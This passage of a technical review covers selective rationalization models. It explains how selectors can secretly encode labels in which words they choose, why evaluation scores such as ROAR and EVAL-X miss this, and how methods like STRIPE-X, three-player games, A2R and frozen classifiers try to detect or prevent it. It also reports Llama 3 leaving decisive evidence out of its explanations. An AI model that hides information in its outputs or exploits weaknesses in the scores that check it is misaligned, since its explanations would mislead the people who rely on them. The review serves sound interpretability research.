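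Marginal encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention network in which one token determines which of two others receives attention. The network predicts as well as possible, and its most-attended token is the marginal selection. FRESH can use attention to choose its rationales, so in principle its selections can encode too, although its training does not reward encoding.

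### Weak and strong detection

An evaluation score *weakly detects* encoding if the selections with the highest possible score never encode. It *strongly detects* encoding if every selection that doesn't encode scores higher than every selection that does. Weak detection helps someone who can search for the best selection without restrictions. But rationales have to be short, so researchers usually compare selectors that all score below the maximum, which requires strong detection.

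ROAR, which Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, fails both requirements. It blanks out the selected features, trains a new model on the rest, and counts the selection as good if the new model predicts badly. Puli and colleagues also examine a score they call FRESH, which deletes the selected features instead of blanking them. Jain and colleagues' training pipeline has the same name, but its predictor learns from the selected words, while this score tests the unselected ones.

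In the three-bit example, the encoding selector drops $c$ and the bit that $c$ makes irrelevant. A new model can do no better than guess from these two bits, so the encoding selector gets the highest mark on both scores. A non-encoding selector that always shows $c$ gets a lower mark because $a$ and $b$ remain, and when those two agree, the label matches them 90% of the time.

EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues train on random masks, does better. Its score is the average log-probability of the true label given only the values of the kept features:

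$$\text{EVAL-X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x_v = w)\big].$$

The highest possible EVAL-X score is the one obtained by predicting from the full input. An explanation reaches it only if the kept values alone give the same probabilities as the full input, so the choice of which values to keep adds no information about the label. EVAL-X therefore detects encoding only in the weak sense that an explanation with the highest possible score does not encode.

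It doesn't detect encoding strongly. When the selector shows $a = 1$, EVAL-X gives the label 1 a probability of 0.7, and that label is correct 90% of the time. The score in nats (units of the natural logarithm) is

$$0.9 \ln 0.7 + 0.1 \ln 0.3 \approx -0.44.$$

The selector that always shows $c$ scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. EVAL-X's predictions don't use the code, but the encoding selector still raises its score by consistently choosing the bit that turns out to be right. Puli and colleagues prove that no selector limited to one bit can score higher than the encoding selector.

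Puli and colleagues also tested REAL-X, with its random masks, on a version of the example with two extra bits of noise, and allowed it to keep only one feature. It made the same choice as the marginal selector on at least 80% of the inputs. In the experiments of Ellinson and colleagues, REAL-X always kept the deciding feature, and they list it among the methods that avoid leakage. The two results are compatible because REAL-X could keep as many features as it needed in those experiments, whereas in Puli and colleagues' test it had to omit either the deciding feature or the one that feature pointed to. Every rationale model limits the rationale's length, so random masks don't rule out this form of leakage, even though the predictor never learned to use it.

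Whether EVAL-X detects encoding also depends on how its predictions are scored. The encoding selector gets 90% accuracy on the three bits, the same as a selector that also shows $c$. Puli and colleagues found such ties for both accuracy and AUROC in their simulations, and conclude that EVAL-X scored by either metric can fail even weak detection. Jethani and colleagues reported accuracy under EVAL-X for the MNIST digits. That was enough to detect the encoding in L2X, whose single pixel was uninformative apart from its code, but it could miss a selector that keeps useful features and leaves out what determined their selection.

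### ENCODE-METER and STRIPE-X

To detect encoding strongly, Puli and colleagues measure the leak itself and subtract it from the EVAL-X score. Their measure, ENCODE-METER, is the mutual information between the label and the selector's choice once the kept words are known, averaged over the selections:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{(v,w)}\big[\, I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = w)\,\big].$$

It is zero exactly when the selector doesn't encode. The combined score is

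$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\phi,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. Puli and colleagues use $\alpha = 20$ throughout. For the three bits, one can calculate everything exactly:

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ or $b$, depending on $c$ (encodes) | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| always $c$ | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| always $a$ | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
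| $c$ and the bit it points to | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

A selector that doesn't encode cannot have a STRIPE-X score below $-H(y)$, the negative entropy of the label, which is the score for ignoring the text and always predicting the base rates. For two equally common labels, this threshold is −0.69. A lower score is therefore a sign of encoding, and one can test a single selector this way without comparing it to one that doesn't encode.

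The proof of strong detection shows that for any given encoding selector, *some* value of $\alpha$ is large enough. For the three bits, any value above 2.5 works. A selector that encodes in only a few texts has a small $\phi$ and requires a much larger $\alpha$. If $\phi$ is 0.001, setting $\alpha$ to 20 subtracts only 0.02, so a rare leak can go undetected. Raising $\alpha$ also multiplies any error in the estimate of $\phi$, which can push a selector that doesn't encode below the threshold.

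With real data, researchers have to estimate both parts of the score:

1. They train a model, as in EVAL-X, to predict the label from subsets chosen independently of the input.
2. They train a second classifier to guess from the words in a subset whether the selector chose that subset. It gets the label in some cases and a blank in its place in others.
3. For each actual selection, they draw labels from the first model and measure how far the second classifier's guess moves when it gets the label.

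In the three-bit example, someone who knows only that $a = 1$ should put the probability that the selector chose $a$ at 0.5. Learning that the label is 1 raises this to 0.64, and learning that it is 0 lowers it to 0.17. ENCODE-METER averages these shifts, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another).

Puli and colleagues also describe an alternative that doesn't need the second classifier. A generative model fills in the dropped words many times, given the kept words and a label, and the selector runs on each version. The researcher then checks whether the label affects how often the selector makes the same choice. This avoids training a new classifier for every selector, but for text, the generative model would have to fill in most of a document believably.

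### A test on cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, with color on the left and two photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The label is the animal in the top photograph if the color is blue and the animal in the bottom photograph if it is red. They compared two non-encoding selections with one encoding selection of each kind on all three scores, where higher is better.

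| Selected patches | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color and the photograph it points to (honest) | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph (honest) | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower color patch, by label (position-based) | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Patch that best suggests the label (prediction-based) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Photograph that the color points to (marginal) | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

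ROAR gives two of the three encoding selections the same score as the best non-encoding selection, and EVAL-X ranks both above the selector that always shows the bottom photograph. Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding selections below −0.69. When Puli and colleagues ran REAL-X limited to one patch, it learned the marginal selection for the entire dataset.

The marginal selection falls only slightly below the threshold, and would have stayed above it with a penalty weight of 10 instead of 20. The difference between its last two scores implies an ENCODE-METER of about 0.023, but this estimate seems far too low. By an exact calculation, if every animal were recognizable from its patch, the ENCODE-METER would be 0.22 and STRIPE-X would be about −4.6. The networks evidently did poorly on the small photographs, since even the best honest selection, which determines the label completely, scored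 −0.34 under EVAL-X instead of 0.

### Words selected by a language model

Puli and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They generated 10,000 reviews from the template about the day and the movie, varying the adjectives and using one of the two possible second sentences in each. In the prompt, they explained how the second sentence determines which adjective describes the movie and gave a worked example for each version. They then asked the model to think step by step and identify the sentiment.

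The prompt also required an explanation made of words from the review. Its instructions were to select "as few words as possible" and then to "include all the words that you looked at". A model that followed the second instruction would include the sentence about reversing the adjectives, or at least enough of it to show which version the review contained.

Llama 3 produced marginal encoding in more than 70% of the data by selecting the adjective that described the movie without the sentence that determined which adjective applied. For "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it", the model selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, the model selected "resplendent" instead.

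To measure the leak, Puli and colleagues kept the reviews with the five most common selections, 8,136 in all. They used 6,102 for training, 1,017 for validation and 1,017 for the test. Both of the estimating models were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a much smaller language model. The selections scored −0.497 under EVAL-X and 0.114 on ENCODE-METER, which gives a STRIPE-X score of

$$-0.497 - 20 \times 0.114 \approx -2.78.$$

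This is far below the threshold of −0.69. The penalty weight hardly matters here, since any value above about 1.7 would lead to the same conclusion. The leak is about as large as in the three-bit example.

The experiment shows that a language model's selected words can leave out evidence that determined the selection, even when the prompt asks for all of it. But the prompt also asks for brevity, which conflicts with that request, and Llama 3 may have prioritized brevity. Puli and colleagues suggest that a different prompt or fine-tuning might help. The test covers one model, one prompt and one artificial template, built so that a single sentence decides everything. It doesn't estimate how often selections from ordinary reviews would encode, or show whether newer models do the same.

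### Does the predictor use the leak?

ENCODE-METER measures what the choice of words reveals about the label, whether or not any predictor makes use of it. REAL-X limited to one feature is a case where the selection encodes and the predictor has never learned the code. In a master's thesis at TU Delft, Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, measures use instead. The thesis compares two predictors on the same rationales, the one that trained with the selector and an outside classifier that trained on full texts:

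$$u = \text{accuracy of the joint predictor} - \text{accuracy of the outside classifier}.$$

The main experiment used FEVER, a dataset in which each example pairs a claim with a Wikipedia passage that supports or refutes it. Nobody can judge a claim without knowing what it is, and a BERT model trained on the passages alone got only 53% right on balanced validation data. Holvoet then trained select-then-predict models with a penalty for keeping any word of the claim. The best model kept none of the claim and still got 82% right. The outside classifier got 49% right from the same rationales, so $u$ was 0.33.

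The comparison with the passage-only model is the stronger evidence. An outside classifier may fail on fragments because it was never trained on them, which would inflate $u$. But the passage-only model was trained on the same kind of input it was tested on, and that input included every word the rationale could contain. A small selection from the passage can outperform the whole passage by 29 points only if the choice of words carries information from the claim.

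The penalty forced these models to do without the claim, but some ordinary models, trained without the penalty, also dropped nearly all of it. Across seven random starting points for each of two rationale lengths, ordinary models kept between 2% and 94% of the claim. Some that kept only 2% to 4% still got 85% or 86% right. The average $u$ for ordinary models was 0.21 when they kept a tenth of the text and 0.11 when they kept a fifth. So joint training can produce a code in text as well as in images and tables, and whether it does depends partly on the random start.

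On MultiRC, the models that kept none of the question or the proposed answer did much worse, with 60% and 64% test accuracy, compared with 74% for the full text. Holvoet also looked for the code in the FEVER rationales but couldn't find it. One rationale for a claim about the Indonesian province of Papua consisted mostly of the word "papua", which appeared six times.

A selection can leak the label even when $u$ is near zero. In the three-bit example, the joint predictor gets 90% right. An outside classifier given only the selected bit predicts that the label equals that bit and also gets 90% right, so $u$ is zero even though the selector encodes. Accuracy measures only how often predictions are right, so it doesn't reflect that one predictor had information that justified more confidence.

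### Dependence on the true distribution

The definition compares two probabilities that researchers know exactly only for synthetic data. Ellinson and colleagues note that in practice the true distribution of the label given a subset of features is unknown, so a trained model has to estimate it.

Puli and colleagues show that EVAL-X can fail badly when its model is estimated incorrectly. In their example, the label is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1, and two other features are pure noise. Suppose the estimated model wrongly treats one noise feature as proof that the label is 1 and the other as proof that it is 0. A selector that shows the first noise feature whenever the label is 1 and the second whenever it is 0 then gets a perfect score. ENCODE-METER would detect the leakage if its second classifier were accurate, because the choice of noise feature completely reveals the label.

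The second classifier can also fail, which tends to make the estimated leak too low. If it can't learn how the selector chooses, the label won't change its predictions, and the estimate will be close to zero. This seems to have partly happened in the image experiment. A low estimate can therefore mean either that there is no encoding in the selection or that the classifier failed to detect it.

This problem is worse for ordinary rationales than for the template reviews, where Puli and colleagues could keep five common selections and discard the rest. A selector that keeps 10 tokens out of 100 has so many possible masks that most would appear at most once in a real dataset. To estimate how likely the selector was to choose a particular mask, the classifier would have to generalize from other masks on other texts. It would generalize well only if it had, in effect, learned the selector's code,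 which Holvoet couldn't identify by reading the rationales.

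## Why does joint training produce meaningless rationales?

When joint training starts, the selector picks words more or less at random, and the predictor has to learn from them. The lemmas of Jethani and colleagues describe the best solution that training could find, which may be a code. They don't explain how two untrained networks arrive at such a code, or why training sometimes ends with a bad rationale that contains no code.

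Three failures can lead to a bad rationale. In *label leakage*, the choice of words conveys the label. In *overfitting to trivial tokens*, the predictor memorizes accidental links between labels and uninformative words in the training texts. In *interlocking*, both networks have settled on words that carry some real information about the label, although better words are available.

Accuracy on new texts helps distinguish the causes of meaningless rationales. A selector that leaks the label can classify new texts too, so accuracy may stay as high as with the full text. Memorized links fail on new texts. Interlocking usually lowers accuracy by a few points.

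### How an accident becomes a code

*FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a negative review of a beer's aroma. The evidence is the phrase "stale cereal grains dominate", but the 2016 model selected only a single hyphen as its rationale and still predicted the right label.

Suppose that nearly all reviews contain a hyphen and that half of them are negative. By chance, the untrained selector keeps the hyphen in three negative reviews and one positive one. A predictor fitted to these four reviews will assign probability 0.75 to "negative" whenever it receives a hyphen. Its loss is then 0.29 on a negative review and 1.39 on a positive one, compared with 0.69 for an even guess. The selector can therefore lower the loss by keeping the hyphen in negative reviews and dropping it in positive ones. It can learn to tell them apart because it reads the whole text.

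After enough updates, the hyphen does indicate a negative label, but only among the rationales, so the initial overfitting has become label leakage. The predictor grows more confident, which increases the selector's gain from repeating the pattern. Because the predictor has hardly ever received "stale cereal grains", selecting that phrase gives no better result than a guess.

A predictor that learns quickly makes this worse. Liu and colleagues found that rationales usually improved when the predictor had a lower learning rate than the selector, and were best when its rate was about a fifth of the selector's. This is presumably because a slower predictor fits less closely to the selector's accidental early choices. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes the same weakness in the selector, which learns to exploit the current predictor's flaws because each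 rationale is scored by how well that predictor does with it.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the problem in terms of probabilities. A trivial token $t$ is independent of the label in the dataset, so $p(y \mid t) = p(y)$. But the predictor trains on texts that a selector $g$ has filtered, and in those texts $p(y \mid t, g)$ can differ from $p(y)$. The selection can thus create a correlation that the dataset does not contain.

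To support this, they trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments classified about 95% of the training reviews correctly for aroma, close to the result with full texts. A predictor trained on full texts got only about 58% right from the same fragments, so the fragments probably held little sentiment, though this figure may be too low because that predictor had never trained on fragments. The predictor trained on fragments also did badly on validation data. Because the selector had no incentive to treat positive and negative reviews differently, memorization is the likelier explanation for most of the 95%, which makes the experiment better evidence of overfitting than of leakage.

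A more powerful language model doesn't solve the problem. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared the 2016 design built on BERT with one built on a small recurrent network. On beer aroma, the F1 score against human-marked rationales was 32.0 with BERT and 41.8 with the small network. In 12.4% of test reviews, the BERT model predicted correctly although its rationale contained at most 20% of the marked words and at least half of the rationale was punctuation or function words such as articles and prepositions.

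Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor results to BERT's final layer, which gives all the words in a text similar vectors. This makes the words hard for the selector to distinguish.

### Color words in beer reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) called this problem *degeneration*. In its simplest example, the selector encodes the class by position, keeping only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other. Such a rationale is compact and sufficient, but it fails the comprehensiveness condition, and only that condition, because nearly all of the text remains in the complement.

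To see whether the 2016 model degenerates in practice, Yu and colleagues extracted the passages about appearance from the beer reviews. Each passage ran from a heading such as "appearance:" or "a:" to the next heading. They counted scores above 0.5 as positive and penalized rationales with more than three separate pieces or more than 20% of the words.

The model tended to pick color words. One positive review praised a "huge tan head" of foam and "thick lacing", the traces that foam leaves on the glass, but the model selected "dark-brown/black color". It correctly classified 76.4% of the reviews in the development set, which was held out from training, compared with 82.3% for a model given the full text.

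Yu and colleagues suspect that the selector's choice of words acts as a code that signals the label to the predictor. Most descriptions of a beer's appearance start with its color, so the selector could pick certain color words for positive reviews and others for negative ones. Yu and colleagues cite the drop in accuracy as support, since a code fitted to the training texts may not generalize.

The drop shows that something went wrong, but a reliable code would have kept accuracy near 82.3%. Colors also carry real information about a beer, particularly when the reviewer calls one "washed out yellow". The networks may have memorized accidental links between colors and labels or settled on weak but genuine evidence, and the accuracy figures alone can't distinguish these explanations.

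### The three-player game

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is a third network, the *complement predictor*, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector drops. The selector trains to help the predictor and hinder the complement predictor. Its objective is

$$\min_{g}\; L_p + \lambda_g \max\{L_p - L_c + h,\, 0\} + \lambda_s L_s + \lambda_k L_k.$$

Here $L_p$ is the predictor's loss and $L_c$ is the complement predictor's loss. $L_s$ penalizes rationales that exceed a set length, and $L_k$ penalizes rationales that exceed a set number of pieces. The second term is a *margin loss*, which penalizes the selector unless the complement predictor's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least $h$.

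Suppose the two classes are equally common, the full text makes the label certain, and $h$ is 0.5. With the first-word/last-word code, the predictor's loss is 0. The complement still contains almost the entire review, so the complement predictor's loss is also close to 0, and the selector's penalty is about $0.5\lambda_g$. If the rationale contained all the evidence, the complement predictor could only guess, so its loss would be 0.69 and the penalty would be 0. If blanks replace the dropped words, a blank at the start or end of the complement also reveals the label.

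Yu and colleagues prove that a selection scheme that is sufficient, comprehensive and compact is a global optimum of this objective. With powerful enough predictors, $L_p$ equals $H(Y \mid R)$ and $L_c$ equals $H(Y \mid R^c)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains after reading the rationale or the complement. $L_p$ can't fall below $H(Y \mid X)$, the uncertainty left after reading the full text, and a sufficient rationale reaches that minimum. The margin loss is zero exactly when the rationale is comprehensive, and the last two terms are zero exactly when it is compact. A scheme with all three properties therefore minimizes every term, and so minimizes their sum.

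### A selector that predicts the label first

The same paper proposes a second change, meant to raise accuracy. An ordinary classifier first predicts the label from the full text, and the selector receives this prediction along with the text. Yu and colleagues call this selector *introspective* because it selects a rationale for a label that has already been predicted.

Making the selector label-aware also removes the main obstacle to a code, which is that a normal selector has to learn to classify texts before it can leak their labels, with only the predictor's results to learn from. A label-aware selector already has the label and only needs to develop a signal that the predictor can decode, such as selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. The complement predictor penalizes such a code because it would leave all the real evidence in the complement.

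The table shows the results on two versions of the appearance task. The models kept 10% of the words in the full reviews and an average of eight words in the extracted passages. The last column shows how often a predictor got the label right from only the words the models left out.

| Model | Full reviews: accuracy | Full reviews: precision of rationale | Passages: accuracy | Passages: accuracy from complement |
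|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 65.7% | 17.8% | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| 2016 model | 82.1% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| 2016 model with adversary | 83.5% | 86.5% | 82.9% | 73.2% |
| Label-aware selector | 87.1% | 68.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Label-aware selector with adversary | 86.2% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 73.6% |
| Full text | 87.6% | – | 87.1% | – |

The results for the label-aware selector without an adversary are consistent with label leakage. Its accuracy was nearly as high as with the full text, but its rationales were much worse than the 2016 model's. On the passages, it left out so much evidence that the unselected words alone gave 85.8% accuracy, more than after removing words at random. Adding the adversary brought rationale precision on the full reviews back to 85.7% and lowered accuracy by only one point.

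The adversary made less difference to the 2016 model. It hardly changed precision at 10%, though at 20% it raised recall, the share of the marked words that the rationale contains, from 80.0% to 85.2%. Yu and colleagues also showed two people the passages with the rationales masked. The two readers judged 43.5% of the remaining texts insufficient to tell the sentiment for the 2016 model and 54.0% for the label-aware selector with an adversary, so the label-aware model had left less evidence behind.

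Even with the adversary, the complement still predicted the label about 73% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a predictor that received no words. One reason may be that a text contains more evidence than the length limit allows the selector to include. In that case, no selection can meet all three conditions, and the theorem doesn't apply. A selector can also meet the conditions and still leak the label, as Puli and colleagues show with their three-bit example.

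The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the global optimum. It assumes that both predictors have fully adapted to the selector, but in training all three networks change together in small steps. To keep the score-function gradient stable, Yu and colleagues replaced the two prediction losses with accuracies, so the selector doesn't optimize exactly the objective in the theorem. On the AskUbuntu questions, they first trained a classifier on full texts, then trained the selector against that fixed classifier, and finally trained everything together. Joint training from scratch gave much worse results.

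### Selectors that compete for each class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* uses a different kind of competition. For the class "negative", one selector picks words from negative reviews and a second picks words from positive reviews. A *discriminator* receives a rationale and predicts which kind of review it came from. The first selector is trained to make this prediction correct, and the second is trained to make it wrong. The class "positive" has a separate, similar competition.

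If the first selector signals "negative" by selecting a comma, the second can copy it, because positive reviews contain commas too. A word like "stale" is harder to copy because it rarely occurs in positive reviews. The first selector therefore does best by selecting words that are much more common in its own class.

Chang and colleagues' proof that their method won't degenerate treats a text as an unordered collection of words. It assumes that, within a class, words occur independently and the selector picks each one independently. Real selectors choose words in context, so the proof doesn't cover them. In experiments, the method matched human-marked rationales more closely than the other methods tested on five of six aspects, three from beer reviews and three from hotel reviews. The exception was beer aroma, where its F1 was only 40.1, against 57.3 for the 2016 model. They suggest that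 this is because aroma passages often mix praise and complaints, while each of their method's rationales supports only one side.

### Interlocking

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* describes a failure that requires neither a code nor trivial words. Suppose each review has two sentences, the first more informative than the second, and the selector has to keep one of them. The paper gives example losses for each combination:

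| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose a poor start leads the selector to pick sentence 2 and the predictor to learn to interpret it, giving a loss of 2. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10 because the predictor has never learned to interpret that sentence. If only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. They could reach a loss of 1 by switching together, but neither can lower the loss by switching alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium.

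Changing the selector gradually doesn't help. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the selector keeps sentence 1. The average loss is $20 - 19\pi$ with the predictor trained on sentence 1 and $2 + 8\pi$ with the one trained on sentence 2. Even with the better of these two predictors at every $\pi$, the loss would rise from 2 at $\pi = 0$ to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$ before falling to 1 at $\pi = 1$, so gradient descent starting from $\pi = 0$ never reaches $\pi = 1$.

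The paper proves a general version of this. For a fixed predictor with weights $\theta$, the average loss $L(\pi, \theta)$ is a straight line in the selection probabilities. When the predictor adapts to the selector, the loss becomes

$$L^*(\pi) = \min_{\theta} L(\pi, \theta),$$

and the minimum of any set of straight lines is *concave*, which means that it never curves upward. A concave function can have false minima at its ends, where the selector always makes the same choice.

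Concavity makes such traps possible but doesn't guarantee them. A predictor that could handle both sentences, with losses of 1 and 2, would give $L^* = 2 - \pi$, which falls steadily as the selector shifts toward the better sentence. The hump arises because one predictor has to handle several selections and does worse on each than a predictor trained on that selection alone. In practice, the predictor also can't learn from sentence 1 if the selector never keeps it.

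### A second predictor with soft attention

With soft attention, the predictor receives every sentence, each multiplied by a weight, so it learns at least a little about all of them. Under certain assumptions, the paper proves that the loss is then convex, or bowl-shaped, with no false minima. But the lowest point usually gives some weight to both sentences and may even favor the worse one, so attention alone doesn't yield a faithful rationale.

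The 2021 paper combines the two approaches in a model called A2R (attention-to-rationale). The selector gives each part of the text an attention weight. One predictor uses the whole text with these weights, and another receives only the parts with the highest weights. The selector and the attention-based predictor train to minimize

$$L_a + \lambda L_{JS},$$

where $L_a$ is the attention-based predictor's loss and $L_{JS}$ measures how far the two predictors' outputs differ. The predictor that receives only the rationale minimizes its own loss plus the same difference term, but its gradient doesn't reach the selector. At test time, the model uses only this predictor, so the dropped words still can't enter the prediction directly.

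To test A2R, the researchers caused interlocking. They trained the rationale predictor for 10, 15 or 20 epochs on only the first sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance, and then started joint training to predict aroma or palate. The table shows how often each model kept the first sentence, followed by its F1 score against human-marked rationales.

| Task and epochs on first sentence | 2016 model: kept first sentence | 2016 model: F1 | A2R: kept first sentence | A2R: F1 |
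|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 14.5% | 61.5 | 10.4% | 69.2 |
| Aroma, 15 | 31.2% | 49.3 | 35.7% | 51.7 |
| Aroma, 20 | 80.5% | 11.0 | 41.5% | 46.3 |
| Palate, 10 | 63.9% | 5.5 | 27.5% | 45.5 |
| Palate, 15 | 83.1% | 1.3 | 58.0% | 27.7 |
| Palate, 20 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% | 0.6 |

The 2016 model's result in the last row is a very clear case of interlocking. Its selector keeps the first sentence of every review, so its choice of text can't leak the label. The model still predicted 75.6% of the palate ratings correctly, probably because drinkers who like a beer's look also tend to like how it feels in the mouth.

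A2R failed in this setting too. When the researchers set $\lambda$ to zero, so that only attention trained the selector, the selector still kept the first sentence in 97.3% of reviews, although in theory attention should have avoided this problem. The researchers suggest that the predictor had come to rely so heavily on the first sentence that its gradients were too small to change that.

In a second test, they added a comma or a full stop to the start of each training review, and the choice of mark matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The real evidence predicted the label more accurately, but at 80% the 2016 model still selected the first sentence in almost every review for both aroma and palate. A2R selected it in about 30%.

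On the ordinary beer reviews, A2R improved F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but only from 72.8 to 72.9 for appearance. The training records fit the interlocking explanation. On aroma and palate, the 2016 model spent its first seven epochs selecting sentences about the overall impression in more than 20% of the reviews, while on appearance the researchers found no severe interlocking. According to *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022), A2R can't guarantee that a model avoids interlocking, and it requires tuning $\lambda$. In the original experiments, though, values from 0.1 to 2 all worked reasonably well.

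The three-player game should in principle also reduce interlocking, because the complement predictor trains on the sentence that the selector omits, which penalizes the selector for omitting it. In the same comparison, it improved F1 on film reviews from 24.1 to 28.0, but on beer reviews it was slightly better than the 2016 model for aroma and worse for appearance and palate.

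## Which changes to training prevent degenerate rationales?

Degenerate rationales arise when the predictor adapts to whatever words the selector picks. The three-player game and A2R each add a network that also learns from the rest of the text. Later methods tie the predictor more directly to the full text, limit how sharply its output can change when the rationale changes, or train it against an opponent. One method removes the separate predictor.

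Wei Liu is the first author of the papers on five of these methods (FR, DR, DAR, VER and A2I). The VER paper re-tests A2I and reports a much more modest result than the A2I paper did.

### Matching the full text

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, argue that a classifier should respond to "great movie" much as it responds to "this is a great movie". Their method, DMR, first trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on full texts. The predictor then minimises

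$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{feature}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{output}}, \qquad L_{\text{output}} = -\sum_y p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x)\, \log p(y \mid z \odot x).$$

The output term pulls the predictor's probabilities for the rationale toward the teacher's probabilities for the full text. For the feature term, the predictor runs on both the full texts and the rationales, and the loss compares the averages, spread and higher moments (up to the fifth) of the two sets of internal features over a batch. The selector gets no gradient from either term, so they help it only by improving the predictor.

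Neither term prevents the model from using a code, in which an arbitrary token stands for a label. If the teacher gives a review a 95% chance of being positive, the predictor can match that when the rationale is only a full stop, by learning to treat a full stop as 95% likely to be positive. The feature term compares whole batches, so it doesn't require each rationale to resemble the text it came from.

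Huang and colleagues built DMR on Chang and colleagues' class-wise method, which gives the selectors the true label. Overlap with human-marked words (F1) rose from 40.1 to 54.3 on beer aroma, but only from 50.9 to 51.7 on palate. The 2016 model never gives its selector the label, so its scores aren't directly comparable.

In *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that aligning two predictors' outputs doesn't necessarily align their inputs. They found cases where the 2016 model's predictor classified the rationales well but failed on the full reviews, even though each full review contains its rationale. They call this *rationale shift*. Among five models they trained with different settings on hotel reviews, those whose predictors did better on full reviews also selected rationales closer to the human-marked ones.

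Liu and colleagues' method, DAR, trains a classifier on full texts, freezes it, and uses it to check the rationales during joint training. Hyphens appear in both positive and negative reviews, so a classifier trained on full reviews is unlikely to favour either label when given only a hyphen. If it gives each label a probability of 50%, its cross-entropy loss is 0.69, even if the joint predictor has learned to associate hyphens with one label. Liu and colleagues report that DAR raised F1 by up to 8.6 points over the best earlier method.

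DAR freezes its classifier, which is the important difference from DMR. The extra networks in DMR, the three-player game and A2R train at least partly alongside the selector, so they can go wrong with it. REAL-X gets similar protection by training its predictor only on random masks. But DAR's classifier has trained only on whole reviews, so its output for a fragment can be arbitrary, and a selector might learn to exploit its mistakes.

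### Sharing an encoder

In FR, from 2022, the selector and predictor share one *encoder*, the part of a network that turns words into internal vectors. Each has its own final layer, and FR adds no extra network. The encoder runs once on the full text to select the rationale and again on the rationale alone to predict the label, so the dropped words still don't enter the prediction directly.

Researchers disagree about why this helps. Brinner and Zarrieß (2024) say in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* that it makes both parts attend to similar features, which leaves less room for a coded message. Hu and Yu (2024) say in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability* that it keeps the two parts learning at the same speed. The second explanation seems to conflict with the FR paper's finding that rationales improve when the predictor learns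 more slowly than the selector.

FR does far better than A2R when the predictor first trains on only the opening sentence of each beer review. After 20 epochs of this pretraining, FR scored an F1 of 52.9 on palate, compared with A2R's 0.6.

Hu and Yu then tested the opposite problem, in which the selector learns to signal the label through the mask before joint training starts. The table shows the palate results as they increased the skew, and includes their own method, G-RAT.

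| Strength of skew | FR: accuracy | FR: F1 | G-RAT: accuracy | G-RAT: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 73.3% | 26.5 | 82.2% | 62.1 |
| 60 | 67.5% | 0.2 | 87.5% | 61.5 |
| 65 | 85.7% | 0.3 | 83.7% | 59.6 |
| 70 | 86.9% | 0.4 | 83.9% | 50.4 |
| 75 | 83.7% | 0.2 | 82.6% | 1.1 |

FR's rationales become worthless while its accuracy stays high, as one would expect from a working code. The accuracy alone doesn't prove that there is a code, because most palate ratings are positive and a model that always answers "positive" can also score well. FR did much better on appearance, with an F1 of 69.0 even at a strength of 75. A shared encoder thus seems to protect against a predictor that starts badly, but much less reliably against a selector that already has a code.

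G-RAT adds a guide, a classifier that reads the full text and weights each word. Early in training, the selector learns to imitate these weights. Hu and Yu add random noise to the weights so that the mask can't carry a clean signal. Later, training focuses more on matching the predictor's output to the guide's. G-RAT repaired the selector at moderate strengths, but failed on palate at a strength of 75.

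### Slower and smoother predictors

*Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2023) turns the finding about learning speeds into a method, DR, with a slower predictor. The argument for it concerns how abruptly the predictor's output can change. A function $f$ is *Lipschitz continuous* if some constant $L$ satisfies

$$|f(x_i) - f(x_j)| \le L \cdot d(x_i, x_j)$$

for every pair of inputs, where $d$ is the distance between them. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, and a low value means a smooth function.

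If the predictor gives one rationale a 90% chance of being positive and another 10%, its Lipschitz constant must be at least $0.8/d$, where $d$ is the distance between the two rationales. For a compliment and a complaint that are 2 apart, a constant of 0.4 is enough, but for two rationales that differ by one comma and are 0.1 apart, it must be at least 8. Keeping the predictor smooth therefore makes real differences in meaning easier to use than trivial ones. Training the predictor slowly is an indirect way to keep it smooth.

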